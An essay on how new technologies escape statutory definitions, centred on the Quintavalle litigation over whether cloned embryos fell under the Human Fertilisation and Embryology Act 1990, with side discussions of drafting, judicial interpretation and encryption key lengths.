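# When new techniques overtake legal definitions: cloning, embryo research, cryptography and AI self-improvement

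## How a legal definition picks out its target, and how a new technique gets past it

A statutory definition states what a word in an Act or regulation covers. Legislatures write definitions because ordinary words are imprecise, and people need to know in advance what a licence rule or criminal offence covers. A definition also determines whether the rest of the law applies, which becomes a problem when someone invents a way of making the regulated thing, or its equivalent, that the wording does not describe. British law on human embryos met this problem after 1990, and export controls on cryptography have met it since the 1990s.

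A made-up clause about fizzy drinks illustrates how a definition limits a rule. It comes from *Legislative drafting*, a worked example by the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, whose lawyers write the British government's bills. The clause requires a notification for each reporting year about "carbonated pineapple soft drinks", and a regulator may impose a penalty of up to £2,000 on anyone who fails to comply. The definition covers only drinks with an alcoholic strength of 1.2% or less, so a maker whose drink is 1.3% owes no notification and risks no penalty. The maker has not broken the rule and needs no exemption, because the rule does not apply to the drink.

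The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* (the 1990 Act) works in the same way, with more at stake. It is a crime to create an embryo outside the body, or to keep or use one there, without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Section 1 defines an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and adds an egg in the process of fertilisation. A laboratory whose cells fall outside that definition needs no licence. It is also exempt from the Act's time limit, which forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak (the first trace of the body's axis) appears. The Act takes the streak to have appeared by day 14 at the latest. The Department of Justice Canada points out in *Definitions*, its guide for federal drafters, that defining a word fundamental to an Act amounts to deciding where the Act applies. The department suggests putting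 such a definition at the front, as a rule in its own right, instead of among the other definitions.

### Fertilisation, cloning and keys

In fertilisation, a sperm enters an egg, and the half-sets of chromosomes from each parent join to make a full set. The egg then divides, and the 1990 Act treats fertilisation as complete once two cells appear. In cell nuclear replacement (CNR), a scientist removes the nucleus from an egg, inserts the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, which already holds a full set of chromosomes, and prompts the egg to divide. No sperm is involved, so there is no fertilisation, and the embryo is an almost exact genetic copy of the body cell's donor. Researchers used CNR to make Dolly the sheep in 1996, and as the lawyer Emily Jackson pointed out for the Progress Educational Trust, people had not thought it possible in 1990.

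Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits, can readily unscramble it. Key length is the number of bits in that string. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. Asymmetric encryption uses a public key, with which anyone can encrypt, and a private key that decrypts. A hard mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, keeps outsiders from working out the private key. Attackers try to solve that problem instead of trying keys one by one, so an asymmetric key has to be longer than a symmetric key to give the same protection.

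### Five kinds of defining feature

The property that determines what a definition covers is its defining feature. For technical subjects, this is usually one of five kinds. The table gives an example of each, from the 1990 Act or the Department of Justice Canada's sample definitions, and a technique that would get past it.

| Defining feature | Example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: how the thing came about | An embryo "where fertilisation is complete" | The same thing from a different starting point, such as an embryo made by CNR |
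| Named method: the procedure someone uses | A ban on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell | A neighbouring procedure with the same result, such as replacing the nucleus of an egg |
| Capacity: what the thing is able to do | An "aircraft" is a machine that can get support from reactions of the air | A machine that does the job without that ability, such as a rocket riding on its own thrust |
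| Quantity: how much or how many | A "bus" has more than 10 seats | The same effect from below the line, such as a convoy of ten-seat vans |
| Function: what the thing is for | A "vessel" is a craft for navigation in, on or just above water | The same job done outside the described use, such as a cargo drone crossing a harbour at fifty metres |

The van convoy and drone examples are invented, but the nucleus example is real. The Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains that Parliament wrote the ban in section 3(3)(d) to outlaw human cloning. The ban described the method people then expected, in which an embryo would receive the nucleus, but the cloning method that was later developed used eggs.

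Canada's drafters dealt with the rocket problem by adding the words "and includes a rocket". The Commonwealth's drafting manual, *Definitions and Interpretation Provisions*, similarly defines "vessel" to cover floating craft and then names the hovercraft. Naming an invention works well when the drafter has heard of it. The Canadian definition of "vessel" instead covers any boat, ship or craft "designed, used or capable of being used" for navigation, including navigation immediately above the water, however it is propelled. This includes a hovercraft without naming it, and would also include a later machine that skims the surface by a means nobody has thought of yet.

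Defining by function is not always the best choice for drafters. An inspector can check records of origin and method and can measure a quantity, but establishing capacity or function often requires tests or an argument about what somebody intended. Definitions based on capacity or function can also cover a very wide range of things. A child's inflatable dinghy is arguably a craft capable of being used partly for navigation. Regulators who pick a number, as export authorities did when they set key-length limits, usually do so for certainty, and they know that the number is only a proxy for what they care about.

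Drafters also choose whether to make a definition exhaustive. Under the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024), "means" normally introduces an exhaustive definition, which replaces the word's ordinary meaning, and "includes" introduces one that keeps the ordinary meaning and clarifies or extends it. An electric scooter is not a vehicle if "vehicle" means a car, van or lorry, but it may be one if "vehicle" includes a car, van or lorry, because a court can still apply the everyday sense of the word. The Department of Justice Canada suggests generic wording, or possibly "includes", where a drafter fears that a definition of a new or unusual term will go out of date, though it warns that "includes" can create ambiguity.

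The 1990 Act used both words, saying that an embryo "means" one where fertilisation is complete and that references to an embryo "include" an egg still being fertilised. The closed word, "means", set the main definition, and the open-ended "include" extended it only to the hours before the first division. The definition also contains the word it defines. The Canadian department cautions drafters that this can create a logical loop, but considers it generally harmless where the definition only narrows the term.

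### Covering too little and covering too much

A definition is under-inclusive when it omits something its purpose requires it to cover, and over-inclusive when it covers something its purpose gives no reason to regulate. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses illustrates both problems with an old classroom example, the rule "no vehicles in the park". Suppose the rule is meant to keep the park quiet and clean. It would needlessly ban a newly invented bubble car that is silent and clean and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Yet it might not cover a noisy, dirty hover car that flies above the park instead of driving through it.

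A rule has either fault only relative to a purpose, and most rules have several purposes. A ban on disturbing noise would serve the goal of quiet much better than the vehicle ban does. But it might also force a politician to cancel a rally in the park, which would defeat the purpose if the politician passed the rule to win votes. It would also be harder to follow, because people can tell whether they are driving a vehicle, but whether a noise will disturb others is a matter of opinion. Lawmakers therefore accept some misfit from the start in exchange for a rule that people can follow. On Bennett Moses's account, a new technique upsets this deliberate balance. It usually does so by accident. A tax adviser who hunts for a loophole is trying to make the rule under-inclusive, whereas the inventors of the railway and in vitro fertilisation had other aims.

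Her best real example is the Americans with Disabilities Act, which barred employers from discriminating against people with a disability and defined disability in terms of an impairment that "limits" a major life activity. Genetic tests then made it possible for an employer to turn away a healthy person who might fall ill in twenty years. The US Supreme Court had held that the present tense of "limits" excluded merely potential disabilities, so that person probably had no claim. Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination in 2008.

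### How courts read the words

Whether a new technique gets past a definition depends partly on how judges read it. Literal interpretation gives the words their ordinary meaning. Lord Sales (2025), in *The Significance of Purpose in Purposive Construction of Legislation*, gives an example from 1967, in which a workman had fallen while mending neon lighting on a cinema. Safety regulations protected people repairing a building, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he had been repairing something *on* a building, so he lost. Purposive interpretation reads the words in light of what the statute was meant to achieve. British courts had moved a long way towards it by the mid-1970s, while American courts have moved away from it since the 1980s. The late Justice Antonin Scalia objected that purposes are too easy to manipulate, which leaves judges free to rewrite a law while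 claiming to interpret it. Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, takes the objection seriously and answers that the enacted words come first, and that outside evidence of purpose, such as the official explanatory notes or the report that led to the Act, plays a secondary role.

Even judges who interpret a statute according to its purpose may not fill gaps in it. As Jackson explained for the Progress Educational Trust, British courts cannot ask what Parliament would have wanted had it foreseen the new technique, since that would be making law. They have to find an answer that the existing words can support. Good judges disagree about how far the words can stretch. The Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report* records, for example, that a challenge over cloned embryos won in the High Court and then lost in both higher courts.

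Courts cannot always read an old definition to cover new technology. In *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v HMRC* (2023), the publisher of The Times and The Sun sought a refund of more than £35 million in value added tax. British law taxed "newspapers" at a zero rate, and the publisher argued that this covered its digital editions from 2010 to 2016. The UK Supreme Court accepted that a statute is "always speaking", meaning that judges should normally interpret it in light of later changes, including technology that nobody could have foreseen. But the publisher lost because European law governed the exemption, required a narrow reading and fixed its categories as they stood at the end of 1975, when a newspaper was a printed object that anyone could read without owning a device.

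The argument from the zero rate's purpose failed. A tribunal had found that the rate was there to promote literacy, knowledge and democratic accountability, all of which a digital edition serves. The majority answered that an online rolling news service also serves them, and that nobody could call such a service a newspaper. A purpose broad enough to cover digital editions would therefore cover far too much else. By then Parliament had already extended the zero rate to electronic newspapers, from May 2020.

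Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but not the principle. He called the advent of new technology "an essentially neutral factor", as quoted in Head of Legal's blog post *Is a digital newspaper a newspaper* (2023). He thought a court should ask whether the new object fits the statute's words, read in the light of their purpose, without presuming that an old statute covers new inventions. The other four judges kept the presumption, so it remains the law, but in this case the surrounding rules prevailed over it.

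### Three ways for law and technology to come apart

Scholars of regulation call the wider problem disconnection. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection I*, ask how regulators get connected to a fast-moving technology and how they stay connected. Disconnection happens when they fail to stay connected and the law no longer matches what people are doing. Bennett Moses breaks the problem down further, finding that a technology may need a law of its own or may make an existing rule uncertain, badly targeted or obsolete.

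A rule is uncertain when lawyers cannot agree on how it applies. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who supplied the egg and the woman who gave birth were always the same person. Afterwards they could be two people, so a rule giving custody to the "mother" became unclear even though its wording had not changed. Drafters can avoid some uncertainty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of the word "vehicle", which plainly covers a car but only doubtfully covers roller skates, and a careful drafter can specify in advance whether roller skates count. Bennett Moses contrasts this with the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's point that cases can always arise that no drafter anticipated. Drafters cannot prevent this second kind of uncertainty, which is the kind that unforeseen techniques create.

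A badly targeted rule is over- or under-inclusive, even though its meaning may be plain. For example, it was fairly clear how the disability statute applied to genetic tests, but many people thought the result was wrong.

A rule is obsolete when it has lost its subject, its justification or its practical force. In 1992 Congress arranged for copyright owners to receive payment for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet, and the statute stayed in force but applied to little. Before barbed wire, some American states let farmers claim for damage by roaming cattle only if they had put up a proper fence, because lawmakers wanted to keep the land open for herds. Barbed wire made it cheap to fence huge tracts, so farmers fenced them, and the statutes no longer kept the land open.

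The diagnosis matters because different problems need different remedies. A court can resolve uncertainty by deciding a case. It can sometimes correct bad targeting by reading the words creatively, but where the words are plain, the legislature has to amend them. Interpretation cannot revive an obsolete rule about tape. Lawyers may also diagnose the same technique differently. One who thinks the 1990 definition of an embryo might cover CNR will call the definition uncertain, while one who thinks it plainly does not will call it under-inclusive and send the problem back to Parliament.

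Brownsword and Goodwin, in *Regulatory connection II* (2012), consider how to keep legislation from falling behind technology. A House of Lords committee had proposed, for nanotechnology in food, that the regulator formally review the legislation every three years, and they ask whether there is a better option. Judges can interpret a statute in light of its purpose, and Parliament can give a minister an "update power" to change a definition without a new Act. Drafters can also try technology-neutral wording, though its value is disputed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) opposes any attempt to future-proof the law, preferring the general rules of the common law to bespoke rules that turn out brittle. Brownsword and Goodwin do not guarantee that any of these devices will work. Flexibility lets a rule keep up with changing technology, but the people subject to the rule need to know what it requires.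 A scientist planning an experiment, for example, has to find out before she starts whether it needs a licence.

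## The 2001–2003 litigation over cloned embryos

In January 2001 Bruno Quintavalle, leader of the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion political party, went to the High Court in London to argue that the 1990 Act did not cover embryos made by CNR. He won that November, but the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling two months later, and in March 2003 the House of Lords also held that the Act covered these embryos. The courts largely agreed on the biology but disagreed about the phrase "where fertilisation is complete" in a definition, and about how far judges may extend wording that Parliament chose without the new technique in mind.

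### Two provisions that missed the technique

Section 1(1), as enacted, defines an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", which happens once two cells appear. It also covers an egg still being fertilised.

An embryo made by CNR reaches a two-cell stage, but it fits neither description because fertilisation never began. Taken literally, the Act let a laboratory create such an embryo without a licence, keep it for longer than 14 days, or put it in a woman's womb.

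CNR also fell outside the cloning ban in section 3(3)(d) of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. Under that section, no licence could authorise "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from "a cell of any person, embryo or subsequent development of an embryo". The ban covered nuclei from adults, foetuses and other embryos, but only when the receiving cell belonged to an embryo. In CNR, the receiving cell is an unfertilised egg.

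Section 3(4) also reflects the drafter's assumption that every embryo begins with a sperm. The 14-day limit runs from "the day when the gametes are mixed", gametes being eggs and sperm. Nobody mixes gametes in CNR, so the limit has no start date. The separate rule against keeping an embryo once its primitive streak appears could still work, since an observer can look for the streak.

### Why opponents of cloning argued that the law did not cover it

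The party that wanted to stop cloning argued that cloning was unregulated in order to force the government to legislate. If the Act did not cover cloned embryos, the HFEA had nothing to license, and the Progress Educational Trust notes that the government would have needed a new Act to regulate such embryos. Opponents could then fight the bill in both Houses of Parliament.

They had reason to feel they had missed that chance. In January 2001 Parliament approved regulations that let the HFEA license embryo research for more purposes, including work on stem cells to treat serious disease. The regulations did not mention cloning or CNR. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, a minister explained that the government believed the 1990 Act already allowed and regulated CNR, and that a barrister had advised both the government and the HFEA in 1997 that this was right.

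Quintavalle also argued that even if CNR embryos did count as embryos, the HFEA still could not license them, because section 3(3)(d), the cloning ban, forbade it.

After the High Court ruled for him, BioWorld quoted him as saying that the government had "no power to license or fund any form of cloning". He was right about licensing, but the ruling did not ban cloning. It put cloned embryos outside the Act, so scientists did not need a licence to create them and the HFEA could not stop them by refusing one.

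### The High Court and the Court of Appeal

According to a ministerial answer in Hansard, the High Court said on 26 January 2001 that it would decide whether to let the challenge proceed at a full hearing in June or later. Mr Justice Crane gave judgment on 15 November.

Both sides accepted that people would naturally call the organism CNR produces an embryo. This helped the government, because the definition itself uses the word "embryo". If a CNR embryo is a live human embryo in ordinary English, only the last four words of the definition, "where fertilisation is complete", could exclude it. The government wanted the judge to apply those words only to embryos produced by fertilisation, so that the definition would in effect read "a live human embryo where, if fertilisation produced it, fertilisation is complete".

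In *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Crane held that the Act made fertilisation a prerequisite and that a cloned cell had not been through it. He refused to add the government's "if" because that would rewrite the definition, which is Parliament's job. His reading has a lot to support it, since the definition begins with "means", which makes it exhaustive, and "fertilisation" is not a vague word. Many American judges would have ruled the same way.

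The government appealed. The Court of Appeal heard argument on 16 January 2002 and ruled two days later, according to ICLR's summary, *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2002). Independent Catholic News reported that the government's barrister, Kenneth Parker, told the three judges that CNR "creates an organism which is exactly the same as an embryo". "Exactly" was an overstatement, because a CNR embryo, unlike an ordinary one, is a near copy of one person. But it can develop in the same way, as Dolly's birth had shown in sheep.

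All three judges agreed with him. They admitted that they were straining the language, but held in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* that this was justified only if the words could bear the strained meaning and the purpose of the Act plainly required it. Parliament had meant to strictly control the creation and use of embryos outside the body. Excluding CNR embryos would leave exactly the kind of gap in that control that had originally worried the public.

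This reasoning is candid, but it leaves the next court to explain why a reading that judges agree is less natural should prevail. The statute's purpose can justify that reading only if everyone can be confident about what the purpose is and how far the words can be stretched to serve it.

### How the House of Lords read the four words

The five Law Lords reached the same result on 13 March 2003, without acknowledging any strain in their reading of the statute. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, they held that the phrase "where fertilisation is complete" determines when the law starts to protect an embryo, not which embryos it protects.

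The argument starts from the circularity of the definition. Defining an embryo as "a live human embryo" assumes the ordinary meaning of the word, which includes a cloned embryo. The lawyer Emily Jackson, who was a member of the HFEA, explains in BioNews' *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* that the important words are then "live" and "human", which exclude dead embryos and animal ones. Both words describe what the organism is, not how it was made. The remaining words, "where fertilisation is complete", specify the point in fertilisation at which an egg becomes an embryo for the purposes of the Act, so they don't apply where there is no fertilisation.

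Some of the surrounding text supports this. Section 1(2), which explains what it means to create an embryo in vitro, uses the phrase "those where fertilisation is complete" to separate finished embryos from eggs still being fertilised, which is a distinction of timing. But section 1(1)(b) extends the Act to those eggs too, so if the four words set a starting time, the next line moves it earlier. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, took this as a sign that the words were of marginal importance. A critic could as easily say that a reading which gives four words of a criminal statute almost no effect is probably wrong.

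The timing reading is possible, though probably few people reading the sentence for the first time would choose it. The Act's purpose persuaded the Lords. Lord Bingham said that courts must "give effect to Parliament's purpose" as far as legitimate interpretation allows, and should read a disputed provision in the context of the whole Act and the situation that led to it. He also argued that if courts insisted on the literal meaning, drafters would feel bound to provide for every contingency, and statutes would become immensely complicated. His paragraph is still a standard authority. 33 Bedford Row's *Statutory Interpretation (Collatory Case)*, a barristers' digest, quotes the Supreme Court citing it in 2023 for the modern approach.

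### A statute that is always speaking

The judges also relied on the "always speaking" principle, which the 2023 newspaper case later tested. Lord Steyn said that the principle applies to Acts in general, except for the rare ones that deal with one particular problem.

Lord Bingham said that the meaning of the words does not change. An Act about dogs can never cover cats, but it can cover an animal that people did not class as a dog when Parliament passed the Act but do now. He also cited a case from the 1970s in which a judge had to decide whether a tape recording was a "document" under the rules of court. The judge held that it was, reasoning that one of the main functions of a document is to provide information.

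These examples help with the word "embryo" but not with "fertilisation". A CNR embryo is a new kind of embryo in the way that a tape is a new kind of document, but CNR is not a new kind of fertilisation, and nobody in the case claimed that it was. Had section 1 said only "a live human embryo", the always-speaking principle would easily have settled the matter. Because the section added "where fertilisation is complete", the Lords first had to find that those words did not exclude CNR embryos, and the principle gave them no basis for doing so.

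### Lord Wilberforce's test

Lord Bingham checked his conclusion against an earlier test because judges who reason from a statute's purpose can end up making law. The test came from a dissenting judgment in the House of Lords case *Royal College of Nursing of the United Kingdom v. Department of Health* (1981), which concerned a method of abortion that was not in use when Parliament passed the Abortion Act 1967.

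That Act made an abortion lawful only if a doctor terminated the pregnancy, which in 1967 meant surgery. In the later method, a doctor inserted a tube and nurses then gave a drug through it that induced labour over many hours. The nurses' professional body wanted to know whether its members were committing a crime. Three of the five Law Lords said they were not. *Royal College of Nursing of the United Kingdom v Department of Health* summarises the majority's view that the Act treats a termination as a process of treatment, and that a doctor was in charge of the process even when a nurse was giving the drug. Lord Wilberforce dissented, and set out how a court should deal with facts that Parliament did not have in view. His guidance can be put as five steps.

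1. Find out what state of affairs Parliament knew of when it passed the Act, and presume that it aimed its policy at that.
2. Ask whether the new facts belong to the same genus, or general class, as the facts for which Parliament made the policy. If they do not, ask whether the Act has a clear purpose that a court can fulfil only by extending it to them.
3. Look at the character of the Act and the strictness of its wording. A court should be slower to extend an Act that is restrictive than one that is liberal or permissive.
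4. Ask whether the new subject matter differs "in kind or dimension" from the old. If so, the court should be much slower still.
5. Whatever the answers, do not fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done if it had known the new facts.

The state of affairs known to Parliament in 1990 was the creation of embryos from eggs and sperm in a dish. Lord Bingham held that an embryo created by cell nuclear replacement (CNR) belonged to the same genus. The two are very similar as organisms. The one difference he saw was that a CNR embryo, if it developed, would become a clone of whoever supplied the nucleus, and he thought this was a reason to regulate it.

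This reasoning depends largely on comparing the organisms rather than the procedures that produced them. Quintavalle thought this absurd, because to him the difference between sexual and asexual reproduction was what mattered. The reasons behind the 1990 Act support the judge's view. The Act grew out of a 1984 report by the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The Warnock Report stated the objection to embryo research as "that each one is a potential human being". It proposed to stop research at 14 days because the primitive streak, which most authorities dated to about day 15, marks the start of individual development. Both points apply to an embryo however it was created.

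Lord Bingham conceded that the character of the Act was not a simple question. The 1990 Act permitted research that many people wanted to ban, but it also used criminal penalties to restrict a freedom scientists had previously had. That makes it look restrictive, which under Lord Wilberforce's approach should have made the court hesitate to extend it. Lord Bingham reasoned instead that being faithful to a scheme of control means controlling anything that does not differ significantly from what the scheme already covers.

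The two cases differ in a way that supports him, though his reasoning can look evasive. The Abortion Act carved a narrow exception out of a serious crime, and stretching it to let nurses do what Parliament had reserved to doctors would have loosened a restriction. In the cloning case, refusing to stretch the statutory definition of an embryo would have had that effect. A judge who wanted to respect Parliament's caution could therefore refuse to extend the exception to nurses and still accept the HFEA's authority over cloned embryos. However, he would still be widening a criminal offence, which this reasoning does not justify.

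Lord Bingham addressed difference in kind by again saying that the organisms were very similar. In the newspaper case, by contrast, the UK Supreme Court held that a digital edition differs from a printed newspaper in kind and "not merely degree".

### What Parliament would have done, and what it could have meant

The ban on gap-filling is older than the cloning litigation. In a speech about how far judges may take the purposive approach, Lady Rose, a Supreme Court judge, cites a 1950 dispute over the boundary between two district councils. Lord Denning said in that case that judges do their job better by filling in gaps, and the House of Lords rebuked him for it.

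Lord Bingham accepted that he could not ask what Parliament would have done about CNR. But he said he could properly ask whether Parliament could rationally have intended to leave CNR embryos unregulated, had it known they were possible. He thought the only answer was no.

Both the forbidden question of what Parliament would have done and the question of whether it could rationally have left CNR embryos out imagine that the Parliament of 1990 knew about CNR, which it did not. But the second question leaves the judge less to make up. To decide what Parliament would have done, he has to choose among a ban, a licence on the usual terms, a licence on special terms and a separate Act, with no guidance from the statute. To decide whether Parliament could rationally have left the embryos out altogether, he has only to rule out that one possibility. If he does, the embryos fall under the Act's existing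 licensing system.

That works when the existing system fits the new thing reasonably well. It mostly did in 2003, but the 14-day limit had no starting day for cloned embryos, and the court could not fix that by interpretation. It also works only when leaving the new thing out would be irrational. In the newspaper case, the Supreme Court said that taxing digital and printed editions differently was not irrational, so a similar question got the opposite answer. Lord Bingham's question is useful because it can be answered either way, but the word "rationally" leaves a good deal to the judge.

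### What Parliament knew in 1990

Quintavalle most fiercely criticised Lord Bingham's statement in the judgment that Parliament could not have meant to distinguish between embryos produced by fertilisation and embryos produced without it, because it "was unaware that the latter alternative was physically possible". In BioNews' *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, Quintavalle called this "complete rubbish". He wrote that the Warnock Report, the government's White Paper and the debates on the bill all mentioned creating embryos without fertilisation, by CNR, and that Parliament disliked the idea enough to criminalise it in section 3(3)(d). If he was right, Parliament knew that an embryo might be created without fertilisation and still put "fertilisation" into the definition, which would remove the main support for the timing reading.

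The Warnock Report discusses cloning, even using the phrase "carbon copy clones", and under the heading "Nucleus substitution" it describes a procedure close to CNR. But that procedure replaces the nucleus of a *fertilised* human egg with one from an adult. The egg would already fall within the 1990 definition before its nucleus was removed, so Quintavalle was mistaken to say that the report discussed embryos made without fertilisation under this heading.

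The committee did consider whether a human being could develop without fertilisation, in the report's paragraph on parthenogenesis, in which an unfertilised egg develops by itself. It knew that alcohol, for example, could start some initial development in an unfertilised mammalian egg. But it saw "no possibility at present" of inducing parthenogenesis in humans, and did not expect it in the foreseeable future.

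In section 3(3)(d), Parliament banned replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo because that was the procedure the Warnock Report had predicted. The cloning technique that scientists later developed instead replaced the nucleus of an unfertilised egg.

In January 1988 the minister Lord Skelmersdale presented the White Paper of November 1987 to the House of Lords. He listed cloning among procedures that people generally agreed were unacceptable, and said the bill would make them criminal offences (Hansard 1988). Quintavalle was therefore right that ministers knew of cloning and meant to stop it. But the minister also referred to "fertilised eggs (in other words, embryos)". He is unlikely to have said this if he had imagined an embryo from an unfertilised egg and wished to exclude it. In 1999, one of the peers recalled that before Dolly many of them had not thought of human cloning as a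 matter for public policy (Hansard 1999).

In 1986 the embryologist Steen Willadsen reported that he had produced lambs by moving nuclei from early sheep embryos into unfertilised eggs whose own chromosomes he had removed. Anyone in Parliament who followed the journals could therefore have known that a mammal might start life without its egg being fertilised. Lord Bingham's sentence is too sweeping as a statement about science, but it is a fairly accurate account of the information Parliament had from the official documents.

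The better reply to Quintavalle holds even if every member of both Houses understood CNR perfectly. His reading of section 1 would mean that they regulated ordinary embryos in minute detail but deliberately left cloned ones unregulated because they disliked cloning. The minister had told the Lords that there could be "no question of allowing embryos to be created or used outside" the law. Quintavalle's evidence helps the government on the definition, because the more Parliament knew about cloning and disapproved of it, the harder it is to believe that it meant to leave cloned embryos unregulated.

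In his speech, the minister said that the legislation should be flexible enough to control unforeseen techniques "without constant recourse to primary legislation", but he intended ministers, rather than judges, to provide that flexibility by adjusting the licensing authority's remit through regulations. But the 1990 Act gave ministers no power to amend the definition of an embryo, which left only Parliament and the courts to adapt it to new techniques.

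### The ban on cloning, read strictly

The evidence that Parliament disliked cloning does weaken the government's case on the second argument, about section 3(3)(d). The Lords looked past the literal words of the definition because the purpose of the Act required it, but they declined when Quintavalle asked them to do the same with the cloning ban for the same reason. They held that an egg is not a cell of an embryo, so the ban did not apply and the HFEA could license CNR.

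The Progress Educational Trust, which welcomed the result, admitted that this "does seem to be contradictory". It argued that Parliament had wanted to prevent the birth of cloned babies and had no objection to cloned embryos in research. After all, the Act allows scientists to create embryos specifically for research.

This defence is weaker than it looks, because section 3(3)(d) forbids replacing the nucleus in the laboratory, even if the scientist means to destroy the embryo the next day, and does not mention birth. The minister's 1988 remark about cloning also came in the part of his speech about research. On the evidence, Parliament banned the only version of the procedure it had been told about, for both research and reproduction.

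A stronger defence rests on the Act's wording, which keeps eggs and embryos apart throughout, with separate rules for each. To bring CNR under section 3(3)(d), a court would have had to treat an unfertilised egg as an embryo, which would have upset the rest of the Act. The words of section 1 could just about take the Lords' meaning without doing so. Bringing CNR within section 1 also allowed the HFEA to permit or refuse it, whereas under section 3(3)(d) no licence could have permitted it. Even so, it is easy to see why the losing side felt that the judges had been strict or generous according to which suited the government, and this complaint is the stronger part of Quintavalle's case.

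### Extending a crime by interpretation

The two provisions also carried different penalties. Under section 41 of the original *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, a person who created or kept an embryo without a licence faced up to two years in prison. The maximum was ten years for something that no licence could authorise, such as the nuclear replacement in section 3(3)(d). English courts have long been reluctant to stretch criminal statutes, on the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what will send them to prison. That principle supports the strict reading of the cloning ban but counts against the generous reading of the definition, which made unlicensed CNR a crime.

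In December 2001, the wording of section 1 seemed to exclude CNR, and the High Court had just declared that it did. But English courts treat a ruling on a statute as a statement of what it meant all along, so the later judgments implied that a biologist who carried out an unlicensed CNR experiment that month had committed an offence. The Act's defence of due diligence would not have helped her, because it was open only to people already working under a licence or the HFEA's directions. She was very unlikely to be prosecuted, but she would have had to rely on a prosecutor's good sense, because the text of the Act gave her no warning.

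The concern about fair warning is arguably weaker in Quintavalle's case, which challenged official powers and in which nobody was being prosecuted. The government had said openly that it thought the Act covered CNR, and any researcher could ask the field's regulator. In a small and heavily supervised profession, that provides some fair warning. The argument would be less convincing where the people affected had no regulator to ask.

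The House of Lords also read statutes this way outside licensing disputes. A 2005 case, listed among the later cases with *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, concerned men charged with belonging to a banned organisation. They belonged to the Real IRA, a breakaway group, but the statutory list named only the IRA. The Lords agreed with the prosecution that the listed name covered the Real IRA.

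### Sixteen months of doubt

The final ruling came two days short of sixteen months after Crane's judgment, but the most serious effects were in the first nine weeks. The bioethicist Klotzko wrote in *A Cloning Emergency in Britain* that after the High Court's decision, none of the Act's provisions could be applied to cloned embryos. Besides losing the licence requirement, the HFEA could not inspect the work or enforce any time limit on it. It had also planned to prevent the birth of cloned babies by refusing every application to implant a cloned embryo, which depended on people having to apply. The government thought the danger real enough to push an emergency Act through Parliament within three weeks, which made implantation a crime but left research unregulated.

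The ruling did little immediate harm to science and stopped no experiment in progress. *Phoney debate about cloning* (spiked, late November 2001) reported that three British clinics held licences to derive stem cells from embryos and that two more applications were under consideration, but that nobody had applied to do therapeutic cloning, the use of CNR embryos to make cells for treatment.

The Court of Appeal's decision of 18 January 2002 put the Act back in force, and for the remaining fourteen months of the litigation a laboratory could again apply for a licence. But its research programme would have depended on a reading of the Act that the Court of Appeal called strained, while a further appeal was under way. If the Lords had agreed with Crane, the licence would have been worthless, and the laboratory would have had to wait for Parliament to decide what to do next. The HFEA granted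 its first licence for CNR in August 2004, to a team in Newcastle.

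## How Parliament repaired the embryo definition

On 26 November 2001, eleven days after the High Court ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos, the government brought an emergency bill to the House of Lords without waiting for the appeal. The Lords passed it the same day. The Commons took it up three days later, and it became the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001. Over the next few years the HFEA used its discretion to bring new techniques under the old wording, and in 2008 Parliament rewrote the definition.

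### A ban on everything except fertilisation

The 2001 Act created a single offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, of placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The offence used neither the word "cloning" nor "cell nuclear replacement". In the Lords debate in Hansard, Lord Hunt, the health minister who presented the bill, explained that such terms mean different things to different people in a fast-moving science, and that the government wanted to stop anyone implanting an unfertilised embryo, whatever scientists called the method. His colleague Hazel Blears told the Commons, according to Hansard, that a list of banned procedures would almost certainly be out of date "within months". She wanted the ban to cover even techniques that people then thought impossible.

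The new Act still used fertilisation as the defining feature, but it covered embryos made in any other way. The High Court had read the 1990 Act as covering embryos made by fertilisation, so on that reading every embryo that a doctor might put in a woman fell under one Act or the other. Because the new ban applied to every method except fertilisation, it avoided the weakness of section 3(3)(d), which had missed a closely related method.

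Together, the two Acts covered embryos even when it was unclear whether they had been created by fertilisation. Suppose a laboratory halved the chromosomes of a body cell and used the cell in place of a sperm. Lawyers could dispute whether that is fertilisation. If it is, the laboratory needs an HFEA licence, and if it is not, implanting the embryo is a crime. The MP Evan Harris raised a similar case, in which a scientist took a specialised cell that came from a fertilised embryo and returned it to an embryonic state. Blears could not tell him whether the result would count as created by fertilisation. The answer would matter a great deal to a doctor on trial, but the law would have covered the embryo either way.

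Lord Brennan, a former chairman of the Bar, wanted to define fertilisation as one human sperm fertilising one human egg. Hunt warned that the more Parliament tried to tighten its definitions, the more easily it would create loopholes. His warning is sound for words that define what a law covers, but "fertilisation" defined the exception to this bill's ban, so a narrower definition would have widened the ban.

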